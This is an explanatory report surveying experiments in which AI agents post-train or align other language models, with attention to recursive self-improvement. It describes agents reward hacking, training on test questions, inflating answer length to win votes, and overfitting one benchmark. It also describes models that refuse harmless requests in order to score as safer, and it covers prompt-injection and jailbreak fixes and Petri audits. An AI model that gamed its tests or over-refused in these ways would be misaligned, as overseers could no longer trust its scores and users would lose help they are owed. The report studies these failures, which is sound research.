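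The rules banned distillation from Claude or any other stronger model. Without that ban, an agent could have fixed a small model by having it imitate Claude, and the experiment would have shown little about the agent's skill at research. It would also have been a poor stand-in for the loop, in which the successor is usually stronger than the agent that trains it. Most methods used training examples built from the target model's own answers, along with templates and public datasets.

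Deception illustrates how this worked. The target model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, can name Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked plainly. It may give another answer if the user offers a \$200 tip for hearing what they want to hear, or if it has to continue a passage that already names Sydney. The agents' best method trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it had when asked plainly.

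To keep the model from learning to contradict whatever text a user added, the agent wrote pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, so it could do well only by telling which was true. The dataset had roughly 2,000 to 2,600 examples.

### What the scores mean

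Chen and colleagues measured progress by headroom closed, the share of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect score that a method closes. With a perfect score of 1, the formula for each benchmark is:

$$\text{headroom closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{starting score}}{1 - \text{starting score}}$$

A rise from 0.60 to 0.80 or from 0.90 to 0.95 closes half the headroom. A fall gives a negative value.

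The evaluator combined results across benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the headroom on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is about 43%. If it closes 90% on two and nothing on the third, the average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't score well by perfecting one benchmark and ignoring another.

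The table below shows the best methods' scores. Its last column gives the size of the larger model on which Chen and colleagues later repeated the training.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 4.5× |
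| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
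| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

These figures don't show which faults are hardest to fix, because the models and benchmarks differ from row to row. Sycophancy came last partly because its total is a geometric mean of three test scores, which one low score pulls down sharply. The winning method closed 68% of the headroom on a test of biased feedback and 33% on a test built from posts about personal conflicts. For the total to be 26%, it must have closed only about 8% on the third test.

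All ten figures are also somewhat too high. Each is the best score from many attempts, about 150 in a typical run, and the best of many noisy measurements is usually partly due to luck.

### How well the fixes held up elsewhere

For each fault, the researchers kept one benchmark that the agents never saw. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. Some of these benchmarks were very different from the ones the agents had optimised for. For prompt injection, the agents worked on text puzzles, while the held-out benchmark had the model use software tools. Others were much closer. For power seeking, the held-out benchmark used new games from the same collection.

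In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had one team work on prompt injection with just one benchmark to optimise. The winning method closed 71% of the headroom on that benchmark, but 2% and minus 12% on two others. It also closed 69% on the benchmark that served as the held-out test in the main experiment, so it would have passed that test despite failing two related ones. Three larger teams working on jailbreaks each improved the score on their own benchmark, but on average almost none of the gain carried over to the other tests. The main runs used several benchmarks at once, which makes this kind of failure less likely, but success on one held-out test is still only modest evidence that a fault is gone.

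The researchers also used Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool. An auditor model receives a description of the fault, writes a new scenario that might trigger the fault and converses with the target model. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. In a jailbreak audit, for example, a clear refusal scores 1 and concrete help with the harmful request scores 8 or more. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, though the company calls such metrics "inherently reductive".

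Models trained with the agents' methods did better than the untrained models on almost every fault, in audits of one, three and five turns. The size of the improvement varied a lot and did not always match the benchmark scores. In the three-turn audits, where 1 is a perfect score, the prompt injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1. The deception score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, which is 28% of the possible improvement, although the same method had achieved 82% of the possible improvement on its benchmarks.

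In both cases, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well in the audit as the winner. Moving from the middle to the top therefore seems to have improved benchmark scores and little else. Chen and colleagues are cautious about this conclusion because they checked only four methods for each of two faults. Small models may be unable to behave much better, or behavior may have kept improving above the middle of the leaderboard, but too slowly for the audits to detect.

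All the audits of the small models have the same limitation, which is that the agents, the auditor and the judge were all Claude models. If Claude models share a blind spot, an agent could leave a problem in place and the audit could miss it for the same reason.

The improvement on the held-out benchmark remained when the researchers reran each training program from scratch on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, sometimes from a different developer. This is a better result than the April study's failure on Sonnet 4, but the increase in model size was much smaller, since the largest model in these repeats had only 14 billion parameters.

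### Agents against people

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the faults. Each had published on the fault in question and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. Chen and colleagues turned the ideas into code and tested them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass that idea.

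A team of five agents working for 6.4 hours costs around \$130 in model fees, at about \$4 an hour for each agent, plus the cost of the graphics processors. A person paid \$150 an hour costs \$1,200 for eight hours.

The comparison favored the agents, however, because the people got one attempt and the agents got about 150. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. This is partly because the score was a geometric mean, so an idea had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. An agent that got a zero could look at the separate scores, see which benchmark was lagging and try again, whereas the people never saw any scores.

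The results on deception depend heavily on which methods are compared. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap, averaging the best method from each of several runs, while human ideas closed 20%, averaging every person's single attempt. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea. The two were also very similar, since both trained the model to stand by its own honest answers. The comparison mostly shows that being able to run experiments helps. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that agents can produce many promising methods, which people can then refine.

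Starting from human ideas did not help the agents much either. In 30 new runs, each team of agents had to implement one of the human ideas faithfully before changing or abandoning it. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

This seems to conflict with the April study, in which starting directions helped a great deal. The April directions were vague and varied, whereas each of these teams started from one specific idea, which may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues tested that explanation on jailbreaks by giving five agents five different human ideas. The agents explored more widely at first, but they converged again within about 20 methods and their final scores were no higher. The April comparison used one team of each kind and the jailbreak test used seven, so the later result deserves more weight, at least for this sort of problem.

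The agents still relied heavily on human ideas. Runs began with a survey of papers written largely by people, and 98% of the agents' proposals on sycophancy used one published technique, fine-tuning the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The sycophancy score was 21% without the survey or internet access, compared with 29% with the survey but no internet access. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be chance. Agents that mostly recombine published methods could make slower progress once they have used up the good ones.

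### Fixing everything at once

A company can't fix its models' faults one at a time, because fixing one may make another worse. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a harder version of the experiment on two larger open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, which have 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week with eight high-end processors each, so a full run had about 16,000 processor-hours available. They used Petri to score every trained model on ten kinds of harm at once, using 548 conversations. The list overlapped with the earlier ten faults but added others, such as child safety and emotional reliance.

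They also changed the formula. Under a plain geometric mean, one harm that did not improve would have reduced the score to zero. The new score was the geometric mean over the harms that did improve, multiplied by the share of harms that improved. A method that closed 40% of the gap on five of ten harms and none of it on the rest would score 20%, the same as one that closed 20% on all ten.

The best score was 21.6% on the 32-billion-parameter model and 38.7% on the 72-billion-parameter model. The average on Petri's scale fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger one. Both models improved but remained well short of safe behaviour under this audit.

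Fixing one harm rarely made another much worse. On the larger model, 141 of 227 attempts reduced all ten harms. The main trade-off was with helpfulness, since a model can look safer on nearly every measure by refusing more requests. One attempt on the 32-billion-parameter model scored 48%, more than double the winner's score, but it failed the researchers' checks because the model had begun refusing harmless requests. Every other attempt that outscored the winner failed for the same reason, and the winner only narrowly passed.

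Both searches had stalled by the end of the week. The agents found the best method for the 72-billion-parameter model with 80 hours left, and their next 112 attempts produced nothing better. A plateau within one generation doesn't show what the loop gain is, here or for METR's agents on NanoGPT. Comparing the two Anthropic studies doesn't show it either, because they used successive versions of Claude Opus on different problems.

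### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

In all the earlier August experiments, a highly capable agent trained a much weaker model. In the loop, a weaker agent would usually train a more capable model. Chen and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5 fix alignment faults in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a copy saved partway through its development. The checkpoint had gone through some initial fine-tuning that included alignment data, but not most of Anthropic's alignment training.

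Sonnet 5 was slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index compared with 158. The economists estimate that each doubling of training efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so a 2-point gap corresponds to an efficiency advantage of roughly 36%. People who supervise superhuman AI would face a far wider gap, and so might an agent working on a successor a full generation ahead.

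The agent had to reduce all ten faults under study at the same time, as measured by Petri audits. It could write or assemble training examples but could not change the training method. The researchers rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the faults, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice that it was being tested.

Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in around 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's score and a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%.

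It did so with only about 2,400 examples, which it built from simple templates and public datasets. Tülu 3, an openly published recipe, uses roughly 300,000 preference pairs, and Meta's Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons. Anthropic describes the agent's solution as "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its own production procedure. That comparison is hard to interpret because the production procedure has to shape the model's conduct in general, while the agent had ten specific faults to fix. The checkpoint had also seen some alignment data before the agent began. A small dataset may have been enough to bring out behaviour the model had partly learned, and might do much less for a model that had seen no alignment data.

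Still, this is the most direct evidence that a model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one. It also suggests that the first condition for recursive self-improvement, that the agent's work enters the successor's training, is achievable. The experiment didn't meet that condition, because the agent trained an experimental copy and Anthropic used its own procedure to train the model it released. The experiment also didn't include a second round, in which the retrained Opus 4.8 would have replaced Sonnet 5 as the agent doing the training.

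The restriction to data makes it hard to say what a freer agent would have achieved. On the small sycophancy model, Chen and colleagues had compared different amounts of freedom, with one run for each. Agents that could use any data but only ordinary fine-tuning closed 4.5% of the headroom. When they could also train the model to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, they closed 18.7%, and with no restriction on the method they closed 26.4%. Sonnet 5 might therefore have done better with more freedom, but the pattern may not hold for large models, because Sonnet 5 achieved much more with data alone on Opus 4.8 than agents did on the small model.

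A more serious problem is that the experiment tested the agent's model on the same audit the agent had optimised for. Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours looking for data that would improve the Petri score, and the 65% is the best score it achieved. Chen and colleagues report no held-out benchmark for this experiment. Petri is harder to game than a fixed list of questions because the auditor varies its scenarios, but the agents that optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark also looked successful until someone tried other tests. The seven-point gap between the agent's model and the released one could be much wider on an audit the agent had not optimised for.

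People had already identified and learned to measure all ten faults that the agent worked on. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) revised the paper, they retitled it *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, dropping the word "reliably". Much alignment research has no benchmark, so people have to judge the work themselves, and success on the ten faults is little evidence that agents would do that work well. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes those reviewers are least likely to catch.

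Finally, Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Long runs on coding and mathematics could weaken a disposition that a model learned from 2,400 examples. A company could apply the agent's data again at the end, but it would have to check whether that still worked on a model that had since learned other habits. Putting the retrained checkpoint through the usual reinforcement learning and repeating the audit would directly test whether the gains last.

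## Experiments in which agents trained models for general ability

In the Anthropic studies, agents repaired particular faults. Other groups have given agents the broader task of turning a pre-trained model into a capable assistant. This task matters more to the capability loop, since a successor has to be good at many things before it is good at research. Progress is also convenient to measure, because developers of open models often publish both a base model straight from pre-training and an official version that their own staff have post-trained. Researchers can give an agent the base model and measure how much of the performance gap between the two versions it closes.

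### One benchmark and ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent ten hours on a single H100 (a high-end Nvidia processor) to train a small base model for one target benchmark. The study paired each of four base models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with each of seven benchmarks, making 28 pairings. The benchmarks covered school and competition mathematics, graduate-level science, coding, calling software functions, creative writing and health advice. The agents could search the web but got no starter code, data or suggested method. The rules forbade training on the test questions or submitting a different model, and a run that broke them received the base model's score.

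In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The base model solved none of the 20 problems in a first check. The agent downloaded a coding dataset, filtered out anything resembling the test problems and began training on about 203,000 examples. Nearly six hours later, training hit a time limit with 38% of the work done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, found a missing configuration file and reached a score of 28.7%. A last training run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%, for \$4.62 in model fees.

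The overall score weights each benchmark by the inverse of the gap between the base model and the official one:

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{\text{official score}_i - \text{base score}_i}$$

Competition mathematics counts about three times as much as function calling, because official post-training adds 27.5 points on the first and 83.5 on the second. With these weights, closing the whole gap between the base and official models on any one benchmark adds 6.2 points to the total. Base models score 7.5 overall and official models 51.1, so an agent that scores $S$ has closed an average of $(S - 7.5)/43.6$ of the gap across the benchmarks.

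The table shows some of the March results alongside official scores from version 1.1 of the benchmark, as Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) list them in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*.

| Agent's model | Results from | Score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | March 2026 | 9.9 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | March 2026 | 17.1 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 23.2 | 36% |
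| GPT-5.5 | Version 1.1 | 27.2 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Version 1.1 | 28.6 | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | Version 1.1 | 32.0 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Version 1.1 | 33.8 | 60% |
| Official versions | Both | 51.1 | 100% |

Newer agents have come even closer to the official model's score. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives scores from version 1.2 for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 53.7 and GPT-6 Astra 50.8, compared with 61.2 for the official model. Opus 4.8 had reached 40.7 on the same base model in version 1.1.

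Much of the early agents' progress may have come from teaching models the answer format, which fits the worry that post-training mostly brings out what a model already has. Base models often fail simply because they don't answer in the right form. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, got 8.5% on a four-option science test where guessing would give 25%. In March, putting a few worked examples in the base model's prompt, with no training, scored 18.1, which was more than most agents managed.

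The gains were also uneven. With Opus 4.6 as the agent, the average score rose from 1.5% to 75.9% on function calling, but only from 1.7% to 5.0% on competition mathematics. One agent trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, where Google's own version scores 67%. However, Google had to build a model for general use, while the agent could train for one test at the expense of everything else.

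Agents can also score highly by distillation, which means training on the outputs of a larger model. PostTrainBench permits this if the larger model runs locally. When Gao and colleagues ran the benchmark themselves, the agent using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used distillation in 10 of its 28 runs and scored 36.4. The agents using GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never used it and scored 26.2 and 27.8. Distillation can't explain the whole difference, but it would stop working in a loop where agents train their successors, because a company training its strongest model has no stronger one to copy.

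### A thousand GPU-hours and no named target

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set a task closer to post-training at a company, which doesn't target one benchmark at a time. For six days in autumn 2026, ten frontier models from ten developers each post-trained the same base model, Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Each agent had 1,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour) on a shared cluster, and \$300 for its own model calls. The agents were told to train the strongest model possible, and that unseen tests and human judges would assess the result. The instructions named no benchmark and did not mention safety.

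All ten agents produced a working assistant. Each had to train the base model to stop writing, because it had never learned the token that marks the end of an answer and would otherwise continue indefinitely. Every agent began with supervised fine-tuning on public datasets, and six then used preference training.

Huang and colleagues measured how much of the gap to Nvidia's official version each model closed, taking the median over 12 capability benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra's model closed 76%, the next best 57%, and the worst 32%, with those in the middle closing around 44%. Each agent had only one run, so it is unclear how much of Astra's lead was luck. Nvidia's version also had its reasoning switched off, to match how most of the agents' models answered, which probably made it easier to match in score. On one competition mathematics test, an agent's model that wrote out long reasoning scored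 66.7%, compared with 21.7% for Nvidia's version.

Visitors to a conference and a website also compared pairs of anonymous answers. Huang and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into ratings. Nvidia's version came first with 1,182 points and Astra's model second with 1,161. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, so Huang and colleagues adjusted their main ratings for length and formatting. After the adjustment, the two were one point apart, at 1,094 and 1,095.

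Using more compute did not reliably produce a better model. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours, when its model got 59 of 60 questions right on a test the agent had written. People still preferred that model to two others whose agents had each used about 1,000 GPU-hours. The agents also differed in skill, so this doesn't show that compute is unimportant, but it does suggest that much of it is wasted in a short project. After seven hours and 39 test jobs, GLM-5.3 gave up on a standard training program and wrote its own, which ran about seven times faster. One of Kimi K3's jobs waited in the queue for more than 30 hours.

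### What a round of human feedback changed

In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model (213 to 276 comparisons), three more days and another 500 GPU-hours. Eight of the ten narrowed their model's adjusted rating gap to Nvidia's version, and the median gain was 28 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's model, which had come last because it often gave very short answers, improved most, from 207 points behind to 35 behind. With answers of equal length and style, Nvidia's version would have been expected to win about 77% of votes against it before the second stage and 55% after.

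Benchmark progress hardly changed, with a median change of 2 points of the gap. Astra's model was an exception, rising from 76% to 87%, mainly because it followed instructions better. Across the ten models, the changes in human ratings and benchmark progress had a correlation of −0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a sample.

Some agents worked out that longer answers win votes. One concluded that length was "the only lever" and changed its system prompt and training answers to encourage longer responses. The median answer from DeepSeek's model grew from 61 tokens to 508. The model that Step 5 Preview trained gained 98 points with answers of about the same length as before, so longer answers were not the only way to improve. A 61-token answer may well have been too short, but an agent that sees only votes can't easily tell whether people want more information or just like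 the look of a long reply.

The model that MiniMax M3.1 Flash trained is the clearest example of the danger. It gained 68 points in people's ratings but lost 18 points of benchmark progress, mostly because its answers no longer ended in the format the scoring programs read. Its score also rose from 2.6 to 24.5 on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, so lower scores are safer. Three other models became safer on the same test in that round, so user feedback doesn't always make models less safe. In the first round, though, three models had already come out worse than the untrained base model. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal for GPT-4o had a similar weakness.

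The same agents did the work in both stages, and the models they trained never became agents, so the second stage was not a second turn of the loop. Huang and colleagues had no comparison group that got the extra days without the votes, so they can't say how much of the gain came from the votes.

### Reaching the official version

The best result so far comes from four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 working as a team. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each copy eight processors and asked the team to turn Qwen3-4B-Base into a single model that was good at six kinds of task. The agents could see their scores on a development suite as often as they liked. They did not know about a second suite, which tested the same capabilities with different questions.

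| Model | Development suite | Hidden suite |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Official version, July 2025 | 66.5 | 47.9 |

The work took 104 hours and cost about \$12,000 in processor time and model fees. The margins over the official version are too small to mean much, and the official model was slightly ahead under the settings the agents worked with. Roughly matching it is still remarkable, because the agents had no human advice and could not use a stronger model as a teacher. But they had access to public datasets, whose publishers had distilled much of the material from stronger models.

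The agents developed few new methods. They fine-tuned on public reasoning examples, ran reinforcement learning, averaged the weights of each other's models and trained the averaged models on their own outputs. After hour 21, every new best model combined training by several agents. The agents were good at spotting data of the wrong length, format or difficulty but rarely checked whether the answers in it were correct. This is worrying in an agent that prepares training data, because errors that look right are the most likely to reach the successor.

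This team caught up with the official version, while PostTrainBench agents mostly fall well short, but it had up to 3,300 GPU-hours instead of ten, a newer model, teammates, and software that ran its jobs and recorded every result. Zhou and colleagues think the software mattered a great deal, but they changed everything at once, so its effect can't be separated from the rest. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about tools. It turned the habits of experienced engineers into tools and rules for the ten-hour task. One rule required a small trial before any large training run, and another made the agent check its data against the format of the benchmark's questions.

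With these tools, GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.2 to 26.9, and the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 12.1 to 19.6. On Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.4 scored 26.7 with no tools, 32.6 with all of them and 20.2 with all except the training tools. Removing only the evaluation tools or only the planning tools also brought its score below 26.7, but removing only the data tools did not. A lack of know-how seems to explain part of the shortfall, and a successor could learn that know-how.

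*Singularity-Bench* (2026) supports the view that agents roughly match people at training models. On its post-training task, Opus 5.5 scored 0.533 and the human baseline scored 0.539, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On pre-training, three Claude and GPT models beat the human baseline outright.

An agent that only matches the training recipe a company's researchers already have saves money and staff time but doesn't make the successor more capable. The successor gains only if the agent improves on that recipe, and matching a 4-billion-parameter model from July 2025 is weak evidence that an agent can improve on a frontier company's best current work.

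### Training agents to be better trainers

The agents described so far had only the skill their developers had given them. Gao and colleagues tried to increase that skill through post-training. Their system, RSI-Dojo, turns published research papers into practice tasks, each with a dataset and a working test. They kept 281 tasks after discarding those that gave unstable scores or failed to separate strong models from weak ones.

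Frontier models then attempted the tasks, and Gao and colleagues kept 324 sessions in which the agent produced a measurably better model and avoided bad habits such as trying one setting after another without looking at the errors. Fine-tuning Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on these sessions raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1 to 30.0, level with GPT-5.5 under the same conditions. It also completed a valid training run in all 28 pairings, up from 15 before fine-tuning.

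This comes closer to recursive self-improvement than anything else in this section, because post-training made a model better at post-training. In the terms of the growth models, a recipe greatly raised research ability, at least on one narrow measure. The student learned from other models' sessions, so the result could be ordinary distillation. But according to Gao and colleagues, those models were weaker at the task than GLM-5.2, while the student scored about the same as GLM-5.2. Choosing the best sessions seems to have made the student better than its teachers. On a shortened version of the benchmark, the student scored 53 when trained on sessions that passed both checks, and 31 or 26 when trained on sessions that passed only one.

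If selection can do that, a model might learn from its own best work, and Zheng and colleagues came close to trying this. They trained GLM-5.3, a much stronger starting model, on 350 records of training experiments, and its score on version 1.2 of the benchmark rose from 36.6 to 45.6. When they had GLM-5.3 judge every decision in the records and left the poor ones out of the training signal, the score rose to 48.2. The extra 2.6 points are a small instance of the loop, since a model's judgement helped train its successor and the successor was better at training models. But the gain could be noise, because repeat runs of the same agent in Rank and colleagues' experiments often varied by about two points.

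Neither group had the improved model train another copy of its own base. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and call it future work. The experiment would give the improved 35-billion-parameter agent its own untrained predecessor, let the agent design the training recipe, and test whether the resulting model beats the agent at PostTrainBench. It would need much more computing than the benchmark now allows, as well as good data. RSI-Dojo's practice sessions contain few successes at difficult mathematics because the frontier models rarely succeeded at it, and the student stayed weak there.

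### Settling on a strategy too soon

Because a score can't distinguish good research from competent execution of a standard plan, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, examined the records of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. They counted a change of strategy whenever an agent switched its training algorithm, data source or order of stages. Only 74 of the 3,557 steps from one training run to the next (2.1%) changed any of these. The rest adjusted details such as the learning rate.

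The starting strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually began by fine-tuning all of a model's weights, while OpenAI's Codex usually trained a small set of added weights. On competition mathematics, agents seldom tried another approach even though scores stayed near zero. Lim and colleagues call the agents reliable executors, but this overstates their reliability, since a third of the runs never launched any training. The runs that did usually produced a working model.

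Lim and colleagues then tried to find what the agent was missing, using Claude Opus 4.6 on three benchmarks. Giving the agent a research journal, a library of practical skills and a second agent to diagnose its models raised the average share of the gap it closed from 49% to 75%. The main agent adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution but none of its 21 suggestions to change strategy. At one point, the main agent wrote a reinforcement learning program as advised but never ran it.

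A person could break the habit with one instruction. When a human told the agent partway through to switch strategy, it did better on all three benchmarks, by up to 17 points, than a copy that carried on from the same point with the same remaining budget. The agent could evidently carry out the new strategy, so it had been held back more by not deciding to switch than by a lack of ability. But the person presumably had a good idea of what to switch to, and an agent that switched more often on its own might not choose as well.

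### Better than experts at choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives a very different picture. The model under test acts as the researcher, deciding what experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and reports the results. The 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, used the same coding agent under the same limits.

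The eight tasks included selecting pre-training data, fine-tuning models and aligning them against adversarial prompts. Each attempt could use one processor for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn compared attempts by how soon they reached a given score:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{processor hours the best expert needed}}{\text{processor hours the model needed}}$$

A model that takes 20 hours to reach the score an expert reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts did on average. The 95% confidence interval was 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the best expert on these tasks, though by an uncertain amount. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

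This is evidence that better planning can reduce how much experiments limit the loop. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that improving research judgement alone would sustain an acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. That calculation assumes that the trend continues and that their eight tasks represent frontier research.

A second measurement gives less reason to expect an acceleration. Regardless of the time taken, the agents' final scores relative to the experts' doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Recent models reach a good result much faster than earlier ones, but their final results have not improved as much. METR's agents on NanoGPT showed a similar pattern.

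### Why the results disagree

The two studies conflict partly because they used models of different ages. Lim and colleagues experimented with Opus 4.6, because newer models gave erratic results or trained on test questions, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn's best result came from Opus 5.5. But the newer model can't fully explain the difference, because the Athanor team also used Opus 5.5, and within an hour all four of its agents had built on the same public dataset. The agents later tried alternatives, but dropped them when they scored lower.

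The studies also involve different tasks. In PostTrainBench, an agent that changes strategy must rewrite and debug its own code within the time limit, so keeping a mediocre plan may be sensible when four hours remain. In TasteVal, another agent does the coding, and the researcher needs only a paragraph to describe a new direction. Lim and colleagues didn't compare agents with humans either, and people working alone for ten hours might change strategy almost as rarely.

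Both findings could well be true of the same agent. An agent that picks a reasonable approach early and refines it efficiently would reach the experts' scores quickly and achieve a high compute multiplier, yet almost never change its strategy. It would do badly where the obvious approach fails. In those cases, a single instruction from a person helped most in absolute terms, but only if a better approach was already known.

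In TasteVal, the researcher also starts with a given problem and gets a score after each submission. Real research often provides neither. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to check and give quick feedback.

Choosing what to study seems to be harder for models than choosing how to study it. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, each labelled with the one that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with them 60% of the time at its highest effort setting, compared with 50% for random guessing. Because the benchmark measures agreement with experts, a model with better judgement than theirs could still score poorly.

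## Whether alignment training makes the successor a better researcher

A model with poor judgement about what to study could still do more useful research than its predecessor if it admitted failed experiments and followed instructions more closely. Recursive self-improvement through alignment recipes depends on such gains, but researchers have measured them less than the other two conditions it requires. The evidence so far makes a one-off gain plausible but gives little reason to expect it to repeat.

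### Three routes from alignment work to research

Alignment training can make the successor a better researcher through the behaviour it trains. If a model reports a failed run, for example, the next agent doesn't build on a false result. A technique that an agent devises to fix deception may also help someone train a model to program better. Finally, an alignment team builds tools for its agents, such as scoring servers and shared forums, and a capability team can use the same software with different benchmarks.

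Trained behaviour, new training methods and new tools can all strengthen the loop, but only trained behaviour makes the successor itself a better researcher. A new method helps whichever model a company next trains with it, and new tools help even the old model. A company that doesn't separate the three might credit its alignment data with a gain that came from better software.

Capability teams may gain little from reusing the methods, because most of them came from general machine learning. Chen and colleagues sorted the 1,601 methods their agents proposed and found that 56% relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning and 28% on preference optimisation, both of which capability teams already use.

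Alignment data can also protect capability training. The model report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents being trained to repair code through reinforcement learning. Some passed the tests by finding and using the published fix, so a high reward no longer showed that they could repair code. The developers wrote training examples based on such cases and added them to mid-training, a stage before reinforcement learning. They also screened the practice tasks and audited the training runs.

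The best evidence on tools comes from Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. At the company Weco AI, they had one agent rewrite the program that runs another, including the code that decides which solution to develop next and what to keep in memory. The underlying models stayed the same. Every version had the same budget for each task and was graded on data it had never seen. Over eight days, the agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven of them beat the best version up to that point, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

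The final version also matched or beat Weco's agent on four outside benchmarks. On a separate set of tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32% during the run, although nobody had selected for honesty. Better memory and checking could have caused both changes, so the results don't show that honesty made the agent more productive. They do show that a company can get more research and less cheating from a model without training it.

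### What the tests of general ability showed

Chen and colleagues tested every trained model's general ability on three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and IFEval checks whether answers follow instructions that a program can verify, such as a required format. The table shows how the best method for each of the ten faults affected the scores.

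| Test | Questions used | Methods with a flat or higher score | Reported falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 300 | 8 of 10 | |
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 of 10 | 10 points for reward hacking, 5 for social bias |
| IFEval | 200 | 0 of 10 | 9.5 to 12 points for five faults |

The five faults with large falls in IFEval score were prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination. Scores fell in all ten cases, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the runs were not independent, because they shared the same 200 prompts and only five base models. One unusually high starting score could therefore have made two or three methods look worse than they were.

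The agent with the best deception method anticipated that a model that learns to ignore pressure added to a question might also learn to ignore other added text, such as a harmless formatting request. It therefore included examples in which the model had to obey formatting requests, and kept only answers that a program had verified as correct. Instruction-following still fell by about 10 points.

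Larger models may be better able to learn new behavior without losing old skills, but they can still lose them. When agents worked on the 72-billion-parameter model, the four attempts with the highest safety scores produced models that had become significantly worse at school mathematics and refused too many harmless requests.

None of these tests measures research ability, so the results neither show a research gain nor rule one out. A model could get worse at formatting but better at planning experiments, or keep its MMLU score but become more reluctant to abandon a failed idea.

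### Why the capability gate let the losses through

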